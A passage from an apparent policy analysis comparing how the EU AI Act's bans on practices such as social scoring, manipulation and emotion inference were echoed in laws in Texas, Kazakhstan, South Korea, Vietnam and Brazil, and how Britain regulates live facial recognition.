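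The study is a limited test of influence because it shows what existed in mid-2026, not who copied whom, and it counts unpassed bills and voluntary guidance alongside laws. One relevant finding is that several governments adopted the EU's category of high-risk systems in their rules on testing, but none adopted its separate category for general-purpose models by name.

### Five laws outside the EU

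The wording of foreign laws gives more direct evidence. Four of the five in the table are in force. Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026.

| Place | Status | Bans that resemble Article 5 | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since 1 January 2026 | Manipulation, social scoring, gathering images to identify people, sexual-image tools | Limits on scoring and identifying people bind only government bodies, and several bans require proof of intent |
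| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability, social scoring, biometric categorisation, inferring emotions | Allows software to infer emotions if the person consents |
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026 | None | Sets duties such as labelling and risk management |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | Manipulation through faked people or events, exploiting vulnerable groups | No express ban on social scoring, but one on fake content that threatens national security |
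| Brazil | Bill | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability, social scoring, predicting crime, live biometric identification | Also bans autonomous weapons |

Kazakhstan's list follows the EU's most closely, but its legislators significantly changed the ban on inferring emotions. They made the practice lawful with consent, so the ban works something like the Illinois rule on biometric data. In the EU, an employer cannot rely on a worker's consent, because the worker may not feel free to refuse.

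The Texas law is stronger evidence of influence, since the state's legislators are not usually eager to follow the EU. It bans social scoring that is based on characteristics "known, inferred, or predicted" and leads to bad treatment, either in a context unrelated to the original behaviour or out of proportion to it. The EU text has nearly the same phrases in the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

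The first version of the Texas bill, in December 2024, also restricted emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive traits, and it placed many duties on companies. After business groups objected, its sponsor replaced it with a much lighter bill without those restrictions. The ban on scoring survived, but only for government bodies, and none in Texas were known to be scoring anyone. The law also bans developing or distributing AI systems with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. That would cover a dedicated nudification app but is unlikely to cover a general chatbot like Grok, which the European ban can reach.

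South Korea borrowed the EU's approach without its bans. Its law has a category of "high-impact" AI much like the EU's high-risk one and sets duties for the makers of very large models. Civil society groups asked for a list of prohibited uses, but legislators did not include one. Vietnam's drafters considered a category of unacceptable risk closer to the EU's, but the final law has a shorter, more general list of forbidden acts.

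Brazil's bill would extend the prohibitions furthest, since it would ban autonomous weapons, while the EU Act exempts military systems. Schwab and colleagues note that the bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Until it passes, it is better evidence of the EU's influence on drafters than on governments.

### Britain chooses safeguards

Britain has more experience of live facial recognition than any EU country but has not banned it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of it. According to Tracol, the judges found the use proportionate but thought officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. The force carried on using the technology.

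On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced a new law on facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will need intelligence that wanted people could be present each time they use it, and each use must be proportionate. Forces will need independent tests for bias. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and police and businesses will have separate codes of practice. The government had already spent £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition cameras.

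The Home Office cited results to support its case. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Reported crime in the area fell 10.5% from the year before, although that alone does not show that the cameras caused the fall. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who had broken court orders or reporting rules.

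The carnival example shows how much the two systems differ. The EU's exceptions cover victims, imminent threats and people wanted for serious crimes. They would not obviously allow police to scan a crowd for people already convicted, to check that they are obeying the conditions placed on them. The Home Office's announcement includes no list of serious crimes and no requirement for a judge's approval.

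Permission to use live facial recognition has also spread between agencies in Britain. In October 2026 the immigration enforcement authorities set their own rules for the technology, including safeguards on watchlists, according to McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026). British ministers could easily have studied the European ban while they drafted their rules. But their police valued the tool and, according to the government, the public strongly supported it. The EU's example seems unlikely to have outweighed that.

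### Why bans on social scoring travel easily

Social scoring appears in more of these texts than live facial recognition does, and the most widely adopted text opposing it is nonbinding. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI with the principle that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. They included China, whose social credit system had inspired much of the fear of social scoring.

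China's signature did not require it to abolish much. Its social credit system consists largely of separate blacklists and local schemes, such as a court list that bars people who have ignored judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets, and it has never given every citizen a single score. Chinese officials could therefore sincerely condemn social scoring and carry on as before. Legislators in Texas and Brazil had even less to give up. Most governments seem to have thought of social scoring as something that another government does, which makes it easy to ban but a poor test of whether bans change what governments do.

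The EU's version could matter more, because its legislators extended it to companies and defined it by the treatment that follows from a score. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* has a chapter on applying the definition, which gives the example of a welfare agency that predicts which claimants will commit fraud from irrelevant facts such as a spouse's nationality. European governments have done similar things. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used nationality in software that selected childcare benefit claims for checks, and it wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

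If regulators apply the ban to such cases, it will restrain governments that wanted to use the banned practice. A country that copies only the phrase, or limits the ban to deliberate scoring by the state as Texas did, would not get the same effect.
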